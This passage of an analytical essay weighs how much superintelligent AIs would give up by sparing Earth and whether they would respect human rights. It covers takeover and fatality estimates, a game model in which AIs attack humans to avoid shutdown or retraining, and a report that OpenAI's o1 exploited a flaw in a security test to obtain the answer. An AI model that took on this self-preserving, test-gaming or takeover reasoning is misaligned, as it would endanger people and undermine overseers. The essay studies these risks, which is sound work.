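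It is also unclear how much of the matter anyone could use. Ord notes that 98% of it is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. But stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would lose little by letting the stars burn for a while, so Bostrom's figures for the loss per second of delay may be too high.

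### What sparing Earth would cost

Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance *d*, the light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*², and Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with area π*r*², so the fraction it receives is (*r*/2*d*)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that AIs with no concern for humans would not give up even that much. He also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to power everyone's bodies. This is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though it would not sustain the forests and oceans.

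Earth has about three millionths of the solar system's matter, and nearly all the rest is in the Sun. If the AIs wanted rock and metal, they would give up more by leaving Earth to humans, because it has about half the mass of the four inner planets. But they could still build a great deal from Mercury, which has about one-eighteenth of Earth's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and make enough mirrors from half of it to surround the Sun.

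The table uses Ord's figures for starlight to compare this version of the scenario with more generous ones, in which humans keep the solar system or the Milky Way. The AIs forgo whatever humans keep, so one fraction of the total describes both. The last column shows how large that concession is locally.

| Humans keep | Power (watts) | Fraction of all reachable starlight that humans keep and the AIs forgo | Fraction of the next larger system that the AIs forgo |
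|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light |
| Solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ of the Milky Way's light |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ of the light of all reachable galaxies |

The Milky Way produces about a billionth of the light from the reachable galaxies, which is roughly the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Leaving humans the whole galaxy would give them hundreds of billions of stars and multiply their share by more than 10²⁰, but the AIs would still have nearly everything within reach. Because the Milky Way is brighter than most galaxies, its share is even smaller if we count galaxies instead of light, at one in 20 billion on Ord's estimate.

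### The loss of time

Humans confined to Earth would also have less time. Bostrom estimates that Earth can support life for about another billion years. If eight billion people were alive throughout that period and each lived for a century, there would be 8 × 10¹⁶ more human lives, nearly a million times as many as there have been so far.

In an interview with Five Books, Ord says that the stars will have burnt out in about 100 trillion years, which is 100,000 times as long as Earth has left. Keeping the whole solar system would not give humans much more time, since the Sun has only about five billion years of ordinary burning left. But the smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so the AIs could extend humanity's future a thousandfold by giving up one dim star and letting people move there.

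A civilisation that lived mostly on computers might gain even more by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggest that advanced civilisations might lie dormant until a colder era for this reason. Ord calculates that the background radiation will be a trillionth as warm in 500 billion years, so the same energy could run a trillion times as much computation. He cautions that there may be no hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and that other researchers have questioned the strategy. But Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation could last forever if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

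Earth's billion years are not a fixed limit either, since humans might build a sunshade if the AIs left them room in space for it. Changing the Sun itself would be harder. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) describes a thought experiment in which a mirror encloses the Sun and lets no light escape. The trapped energy makes the Sun swell and its centre cool, so it burns more slowly and lasts far longer. This would not help people outside the mirror, who would get no sunlight. It suggests a possible conflict, since AIs that wanted to save the Sun's fuel for a colder universe would want it to burn slowly, while humans need it to keep shining as it does now.

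### Waste heat

Leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth's sunlight would not be enough to keep the planet habitable, because the collectors would also give off heat. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a *Dyson sphere*, which is a swarm or shell of collectors around a star, gives off as much energy overall as it takes in. Energy used for computing, for example, ends up as waste heat.

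If collectors inside Earth's orbit absorbed nearly all the Sun's light, left a gap for Earth, and radiated their heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its usual sunlight plus roughly the same amount of energy as infrared. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy would raise Earth's temperature by about 19%, or around 50°C. Melting ice and extra water vapour would warm it further.

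Solar collectors outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would radiate heat inwards. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters concludes that life on Earth could survive a structure made of solar panels only if the structure lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. A complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

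Peters suggests a partial swarm instead, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. But it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. That is more than the mass of all the silicate rock in Mercury, so the AIs would have to mine a larger planet such as Venus.

With this design, the AIs would give up 96% of the Sun's power to spare Earth, rather than one part in 2.2 billion. They could probably keep more by using collectors that sent their heat away from Earth. The Sun's entire output is only 10⁻²⁰ of the starlight within reach, so losing most of it would matter mainly at the start, when the AIs had no other star. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm capturing a third of the Sun's power could take just six hours to launch fusion-powered probes towards every reachable galaxy. With the power from Peters's partial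 swarm, this would take about two days.

The AIs would therefore give up little by sparing Earth, but they would have to plan for it. They would have to treat overheating the planet as a violation of people's rights, just as they would treat blocking its sunlight.

### Rivals and unknown physics

All these totals assume that there are no other civilisations. If others are also expanding, their territories will eventually meet, and each will get only part of what it could have reached alone. Ord calculates that a civilisation up to 33 billion light years away today could compete for some of the same galaxies. If rivals were going to take nine-tenths of the region anyway, the AIs would deprive humans of only a tenth as much as the totals imply. If humans kept only the Milky Way, they would then have one part in 100 million of the remaining tenth.

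Some evidence suggests that such rivals are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg found that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. None seems to have come, but we can infer little from this about more distant or more recent civilisations. Ord explains that a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so astronomers might see nothing unusual until it was almost here.

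The totals also depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes its density stays constant. If it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would leave humans and AIs with less time.

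### What the figures leave out

The figures measure what humans could have had without the AIs, which may be much more than they would have had. Humans might have died out early, chosen to stay in the solar system, or left most galaxies untouched. The loss may therefore be smaller than the totals, although even a slight chance of settling billions of galaxies is a chance at far more resources than Earth contains.

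The figures also don't measure how valuable any of it would be. A computer could use 10⁸⁵ operations to run happy lives, run miserable lives or calculate pi. The fraction of starlight a place receives doesn't measure its value either. Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the power in the reachable universe but has all the known life.

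## Arguments and models on whether superintelligences would respect human rights

The spared-Earth outcome assumes that superintelligent AIs respect human rights. Several writers have argued that real ones might, because it would benefit them, because other civilisations would expect it, or because they would care about humans at least a little.

### Law between the strong and the weak

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it matters little to them whether the locals share their values. They want low prices and safety from theft and violence. Hanson concludes that humans should care most that robots obey a law protecting property. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their investments for a long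 time, however strange the world became.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that humans could not expect to survive for long alongside an AI that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson points out that trade, contracts and treaties already let people live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. He thinks a more sensible fear is that robots will steal, or that they will outbid humans for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Savings would help people who were outbid. Most horses could not earn their keep once cars had replaced them, and they had no property to live on. Humans can own property, and if their rights to it were secure, modest savings today could support many descendants, even if nobody wanted to hire them.

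Hanson adds that differing tastes can reduce competition, since people who prefer mountain views leave more sea views for everyone else. But AIs with alien goals would still want the same stars as everyone else, so this point is less reassuring about superintelligences.

The main objection to Hanson is that the law needs someone to enforce it. Retirees are safe because the local police protect them, but humans would depend on some robots to protect them from others. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, was sceptical for this reason but partly changed her mind. She reasons that one powerful AI facing one person would take the person's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. But under law, a large group of agents in effect commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack, so an agent strong enough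 to rob a neighbour still has to face the rest.

Grace gives two reasons such a group might hold together even if its members felt no sympathy for one another. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, and each recruit might report the plot. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, it can more easily rob another, so many of the conspirators could expect to become victims themselves. Compassion and conformity also help keep the peace today, but Grace doesn't count on AIs having either.

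On this account, the number of powerful agents matters more than the weakness of humans. An AI stronger than everyone else combined could ignore the law, and three AIs that together matched everyone else could conspire more easily than millions could.

Even millions of AIs might agree to exclude only humans. Grace sees a particular danger in any obvious dividing line in society. Each AI can safely turn on humans if it expects the others to, and if no other group stands out so clearly, robbing humans sets no precedent that would worry the AIs. She suggests blurring the line with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and Hanson recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions. The spared-Earth outcome is nearly the opposite, with humans on one planet and AIs everywhere else.

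### A prisoner's dilemma and a way out

Law might also affect whether humans and AIs want to fight. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models the conflict as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Under current law, AIs are property. A company whose AI had unwanted goals would want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI would foresee this and want to disable the company and anyone likely to help the company. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the AIs' first.

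| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them if possible.

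One possible remedy is to give AIs basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the AIs work for them but would have to treat them less harshly. In the model, the payoff to AIs that obeyed would rise from 0 to 1,500, and the payoff to humans would fall from 5,000 to 3,500. The result would be a limited peace, because the AIs would now do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would do better by exploiting the AIs than by ignoring them.

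This peace is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the total to divide must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack by humans yielded only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the rights later, since any gain to the AIs from those rights is a loss to humans. Salib and Goldstein conclude that AIs would have little reason to trust a promise of such rights.

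In the spared-Earth outcome, humans, rather than AIs, hold the negative rights. The AIs give up land and sunlight to honour these rights and may get nothing in return. If the AIs acted only from self-interest, humans would have as little reason to trust them as AIs would have to trust humans in the reverse case.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model of a sale, buyer and seller each get 3 if both keep their word. If only one cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both refuse to perform, each gets 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without enforcement there is no sale. If a court makes a lone cheat pay damages, the cheat and the victim each get 2, so both sides do best by keeping their word.

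A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because whoever broke it would leave no court for the victim to sue in. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001. The larger game then looks like this:

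| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side should now trade if it expects the other to trade, but should still attack if it expects an attack, so peace depends on what each expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would also help with this by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

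The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but this is true only if the preference is weak. Suppose a player values each round at a fraction δ of the round before. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. A player who discounted the future by more than 0.06% per round would rather attack, however long the trading could continue. If there were thousands of trades a day, even an impatient AI might have a discount rate per round below this limit. But a small chance in each round that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

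Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, these groups have much the same abilities, and each can produce things the other wants.

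Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to offer even a superintelligence that could do everything better. They rely on the principle of *comparative advantage*, which says that it can be worth hiring someone less skilled if your own time is valuable enough. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

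An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live and the AI can save its own for mathematics. If it is short of energy, humans are a burden because they use energy and do less with it than the AI could. The AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

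An AI that wants every star within reach is always short of energy in this sense, because it could always use more. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might remove a shortage by inventing fusion reactors, but they would not end this one.

Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade could not restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, they would have no reason to accept less than everything. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability. They would deny even these AIs an unrestricted right to improve or copy themselves, as the AIs in the spared-Earth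 outcome have already done, because either could upset the balance between AIs and humans.

### Property that the AIs rely on

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, thinks humans could be safe even if they had no useful skills. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he imagines humans living entirely off land, shares and other investments while AIs do all the work. AIs would earn wages and own property under the same system as humans. He thinks they would leave human property alone because taking it would make their own less secure.

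Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They could win a war against Alaska, and together they have enough votes to change the constitution. But after such a seizure, people everywhere would wonder whether they might be next and have less reason to work or invest. He also cites Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories after the 1917 revolution. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

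Earth's small value strengthens this argument. Suppose an AI owns all the Sun's light except the part that reaches Earth. Seizing that part would increase its wealth by about one part in 2.2 billion. If doing so raised its chance of losing everything by more than one in 2.2 billion, it would be better off leaving Earth alone.

But the added risk might be zero. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could exclude only those who produce nothing. Productive AIs would have little to fear from such a rule, since nobody gains by driving out useful workers. Assadi answers that an AI useful now may not be useful later. He imagines A, B and C AIs, in increasing order of ability. The A AIs can expect newer models to replace them one day, leaving them in the same position as humans, with savings but no work. They therefore have a reason to oppose any rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

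Assadi acknowledges that AIs might avoid this fate by upgrading themselves, but asks why humans couldn't keep upgrading too. Filan thinks AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, because their designers could plan for upgrades from the start, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded.

Some AIs might be so advanced that they never expected to become obsolete. Filan supposes that these make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi replies that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, which could cost more than the humans' property was worth. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

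Assadi's argument is more convincing for the early years of an AI economy than for the billions of years that follow. Filan notes that AIs might eventually reach the limit of what anyone can do with each atom, after which no better model would replace them. Assadi replies that fashions would still change, so an AI that was perfect for one kind of work might lose its job to another AI. He admits that this is speculative.

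The argument also holds only if there are many AIs with separate interests. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI to match humans in all areas might effectively be a single actor, even if it ran as millions of copies, because copies with identical goals could coordinate so well. Such an AI could take humans' property without worrying that its copies might then take its own.

### Norms shared with other civilisations

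An AI that feared nobody on Earth might still care what other civilisations thought of it. Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for powerful beings that may share norms at a cosmic scale. These could include gods or, if we live in a simulation, its operators. He thinks such a host probably exists and that a new superintelligence would have reason to follow any norms it has.

Bostrom suggests how members of the host could influence an AI on Earth even though they are too far away to reach it. The AI might care about what happens in places the host controls, and the host could treat those places better or worse depending on how it predicted the AI would behave. The AI might also meet members of the host later, as it spread through space. If it expected to meet something stronger than itself, it could have a selfish reason to follow a rule that protects the weak.

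Bostrom also thinks there are moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. He compares the newcomer to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment who is strong enough to close the window but ought to leave it open because everyone else has asked for it to be open. He expects superintelligences to comply if it is in their interest, but if the only reasons to comply are moral, superintelligences might do so only if they already wanted to be moral.

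Even an AI that obeyed the host might not protect humans, because nobody knows what the host's norms are. Bostrom lists several ways in which the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of available energy. The people of Earth would have almost no influence if votes were allocated by energy. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs whose creators failed to control them. If such AIs usually ended up with the same goal, the host might welcome another AI that shared it, whatever its creators had wanted.

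Critch's norm of respecting boundaries would protect humans more directly, because it requires their consent. Critch thinks civilisations could converge on the norm without ever meeting, by reasoning about one another, which is what "acausal" means in the title *Acausal normalcy*.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how cooperation without contact could work. If two copies of the same program play it in separate rooms, each can infer that the other will do whatever it does, so each should cooperate. Similar but not identical players can reason the same way. Suppose a player in Salib and Goldstein's first game thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *q*. Its average payoff is 3,000*q* if it cooperates and 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*) if it attacks, so cooperating is better only if *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

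Two superintelligences might reason similarly enough to meet this condition, but a superintelligence and a human probably would not, so the AI would need some other reason to include humans in the arrangement. Powerful civilisations could agree to respect one another's boundaries without protecting creatures that could never threaten or reward them.

In early tests, a researcher asked several current language models about cosmic norms and gave them written constitutions to see whether these would change their answers. Each family of models tended towards its own position, and the constitutions did not easily stop the models from reasoning in human-centred terms. This is mildly reassuring, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are weak evidence of what beings with other origins would agree on. The answers also do not show what the models would do if they had the power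 to take the rest of the universe.

### A little sunlight

In his essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky argues against a more casual reason for optimism, which is that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no use for Earth's small part of it. He compares a superintelligence to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but being rich isn't a reason to do it. Likewise, an AI that enclosed the Sun would have slightly less energy for its own goals if it left a gap for Earth, so it would need some reason to leave one.

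Yudkowsky doubts that humans could trade for the sunlight. He compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued a cookie that much, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that superintelligences would trade with humans rather than take their resources. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours, even though Freedonia is better at making both. Freedonia therefore does better by trading than by working alone, but it might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans who reached America did not always find its inhabitants' labour more profitable than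 their land.

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to be easygoing enough to stop after taking a little of the Sun's light, because companies train AIs to solve hard problems, which requires persistence. In one security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to launch a new copy of the program and made that copy reveal the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious successor to do its work.

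His argument applies to an AI that doesn't care whether it spares Earth, or only very weakly prefers to. Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that an AI must give up to spare Earth, and *v* the largest fraction it would be willing to give up. An indifferent AI has a *v* of zero, so it takes the sunlight however small *c* is. An AI with a weak preference takes it whenever *v* is less than *c*. If the Sun is the AI's only resource, *c* is at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

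The argument doesn't apply to an AI with a side constraint, because such an AI never compares *v* with *c*. It would spare Earth even if that meant giving up half of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might spare Earth if it cared about something that lived there, but he does not believe anyone knows how to build an AI that cares about humans in the right way.

His remark about lazy AIs does raise a problem for side constraints. An AI forbidden to violate rights might build a successor without that constraint. To prevent this, the constraint would also have to forbid creating AIs that lack it.

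### The dispute over slight concern

An AI with no side constraint might still care about humans a little. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues, as Nesov does, that slight concern would often be enough to keep people alive. He thinks sparing them would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By Ord's figures, a year's delay would lose the AIs one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that even preserving Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of their eventual resources.

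Greenblatt estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. These estimates exclude cases where the AIs gain power through deals with humans that they largely honour. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He considers three ways in which people might die. The AIs' industry might make Earth uninhabitable, which he thinks has a 15% chance of causing extinction. The AIs might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds about 4%. Or they might kill people to gain or keep power, which has a 5% chance of causing extinction if industry does not. These add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all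 people.

The risk from industry depends most on whether the AIs care at least slightly about human survival. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. A slight motive might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, if they were competing so fiercely that none could risk a delay, or if they never got round to such a small task. He also thinks there is a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, and would be willing to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

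Greenblatt believes the motive could come from the AIs' own preferences or from trade. Other civilisations that cared about humans might offer the AIs something in return for keeping humans alive, either after meeting the AIs or through the coordination without contact that Critch describes. Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of his optimism about slight concern depended on trade.

Nate Soares, who has written with Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence, replied that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that the existing population was unlikely to be what best satisfied them. An AI might, for example, prefer some other kind of human or something only loosely based on humans. Soares also doubted that AIs would keep records of people to sell to aliens, and thought most ways of doing so would involve something most people would call death.

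Another critic argued that an AI that cared slightly about humans might not spend even a slight fraction of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe is also a lot, about 20 galaxies by Ord's count. An AI that liked humans but liked 20 galaxies more would not give up the galaxies to spare the humans.

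One commenter imagined an AI that values each star it controls at 1,000 points and loses one point for each person it kills. For this AI, killing all eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter supposed that it would accept a small delay to avoid killing everyone. But if at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, as Ord estimates, the AI would lose at least 200 billion of them by waiting a year. It would lose eight million in about 20 minutes, so it would kill everyone rather than wait half an hour.

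Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to use perhaps a billionth of its resources to spare humans, even after discovering how much that was. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. People who would refuse however much they stood to gain are close to having a side constraint, so Greenblatt's case is strongest where the AIs' concern is least like an ordinary preference. Critics objected that only a few possible minds would respect existing beings in this way, and that humans are the only example we have. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that AIs would develop some such respect without a special effort to instil it.

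John Clark Levin later criticised the estimates for a different reason. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back. He thinks they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industry, since that would require the AIs to disempower them almost instantly.

Greenblatt and Soares agree that humans would lose control of the future even if they survived. Survival could also mean much less than it does in the spared-Earth outcome. Greenblatt notes that AIs that cared only slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters, or scan their brains and run them on computers, which might take only about a trillionth of the AIs' resources. A side constraint that protected people's homes and land as well as their lives would forbid boiling the oceans, and would allow scanning people's brains and running them on computers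 only with their consent.

### Present holdings and unclaimed stars

Even if some of these arguments succeed, they apply only to what people already have or can earn. Assadi's argument covers land, shares and savings. Salib and Goldstein's covers whatever humans receive for their goods and labour. A norm of respecting boundaries requires consent from whoever is on the other side, so it doesn't protect a galaxy where nobody lives.

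Unclaimed resources are therefore open to the AIs unless humans already have some right to them, as they do on the more demanding readings of the Lockean proviso. Shareholders in a company that settled space might receive part of what it found, but only as investors, and people without shares would get nothing. A secure property system could also make it harder for humans to obtain a share later, because the rules that kept AIs from seizing Earth would also keep humans from taking stars the AIs already owned.

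## How theories of value judge the loss

If AIs left people everything they already had and took just the unclaimed stars, humans would lose only possibilities. How bad that is depends on what makes one outcome better than another, and moral theories disagree widely about this. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that the AIs' own projects are worth nothing, so all the value in this outcome is on Earth.

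### A gamble that measures value

In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse use gambles to score whole futures. Extinction, with nothing worthwhile to replace humanity, scores 0, and a future that goes about as well as it feasibly could scores 1. Any other future scores *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the future that scores 1 and extinction otherwise.

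Imagine a button that swaps a guaranteed spared Earth for a gamble between a flourishing cosmos and extinction. If *V* is the value that a theory assigns to an outcome, pressing the button makes things better in expectation only if the chance of the flourishing cosmos is greater than

*p* = [*V*(spared Earth) − *V*(extinction)] / [*V*(flourishing cosmos) − *V*(extinction)].

Earth alone ranges from little better than extinction when *p* is low to nearly as good as the whole cosmos when *p* is high.

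Suppose that people make the most of the spared Earth, with a hundred billion of them living there at any time, each for a century, throughout the billion years that Earth stays habitable. That makes 10¹⁸ good lives. The flourishing cosmos contains 10³⁵ equally good lives, which is Bostrom's estimate for biological humans.

### Linear views

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom observes that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy. He supposes that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ people, so the 10¹³ stars of the local supercluster could sustain 10²³ at once. If those lives would be worth living, every year of delay in reaching the stars loses a vast amount of value. This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

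Bostrom thinks the astronomical waste argument is really an argument for safety. Any delay that people could now cause or prevent would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years, and a civilisation that never reaches them loses all of that time. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing such risks should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Most writers have followed him in emphasising risk over delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* notes that the phrase first meant the cost of delay but now usually means the cost of expansion that fails or goes wrong.

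If the AIs' projects are worthless, the spared-Earth outcome is expansion gone wrong. Compared with the flourishing cosmos, extinction loses 10³⁵ lives. The spared-Earth outcome loses 10³⁵ minus 10¹⁸, which is smaller by only one part in 10¹⁷. So on a linear view, *p* is 10⁻¹⁷, about the chance of guessing one particular second out of the last three billion years. If the cosmos could hold 10⁵⁸ simulated lives instead, *p* would be 10⁻⁴⁰, though people on Earth could then run simulations too.

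"Almost as bad as extinction" is a statement about proportions. Extinction would still mean 10¹⁸ fewer lives than the spared-Earth outcome, about ten million times the number of people who have ever lived. Someone with a linear view therefore has strong reason to prefer a spared Earth to a dead one, though far stronger reason to prefer a future in which humanity also has the cosmos.

Giving humans a larger share does little to change this. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even if an ideal society filled the Milky Way, the best feasible future would be about 20 billion times better, because it would use every galaxy within reach. They add that using every galaxy is not enough, because the best ways of using matter may produce far more value than ordinary good ones, and on a linear view nothing makes up for using most of the cosmos inefficiently. A cosmos full of free and happy people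 might therefore fall far short of the best. Even if it achieved only a thousandth of the possible value, *p* would still be just 10⁻¹⁷ measured against that cosmos, and 10⁻²⁰ measured against the best.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require utilitarianism. It works equally well if friendship, beauty or noble character matters for its own sake, provided that a good life counts for no less when many others are living well or when it comes later. He thinks these conditions can be relaxed a little. If variety matters, for example, and each additional life adds less of it, the conclusion still holds as long as some other large part of what matters keeps growing with each good life.

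He also allows some discounting of the future, but only if it is very slight or fades with time. At a constant rate of one part in a million per year, a life a billion years from now would count for about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of its full value. Most reachable galaxies are more than a billion light years away. This discount would barely matter within a human lifetime and would leave much of the Milky Way's value intact, but it would erase nearly all the value beyond the nearest galaxies.

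The obvious objection is that it would be monstrous to press the button at odds of one in 10¹⁷. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a linear view only ranks outcomes and prospects, so someone could hold it and also accept a rule against gambles of this kind. Side constraints, for example, would forbid pressing the button because it would almost certainly kill eight billion people who hadn't agreed to it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because it seems wrong even to rank the gamble as better, whether or not anyone may take it.

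The philosopher Emma Curran raises a related difficulty about what we owe to particular people. Many philosophers doubt that weak claims can add up to outweigh a strong one. For example, perhaps preventing any number of mild headaches wouldn't justify letting someone die. Curran argues that if this is right, the case for helping people in the far future faces a serious problem, because each of them has only an extremely weak claim to our help. With the button, each living person faces almost certain death, while each possible person gains at most one chance in 10¹⁷ of existing. This is an objection to acting on the total, which could still be a correct measure of how good the outcome is.

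### Bounded views

Many people would think a good enough Earth is most of what anyone could want from the future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, a guarantee of this utopia is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, with painless extinction otherwise.

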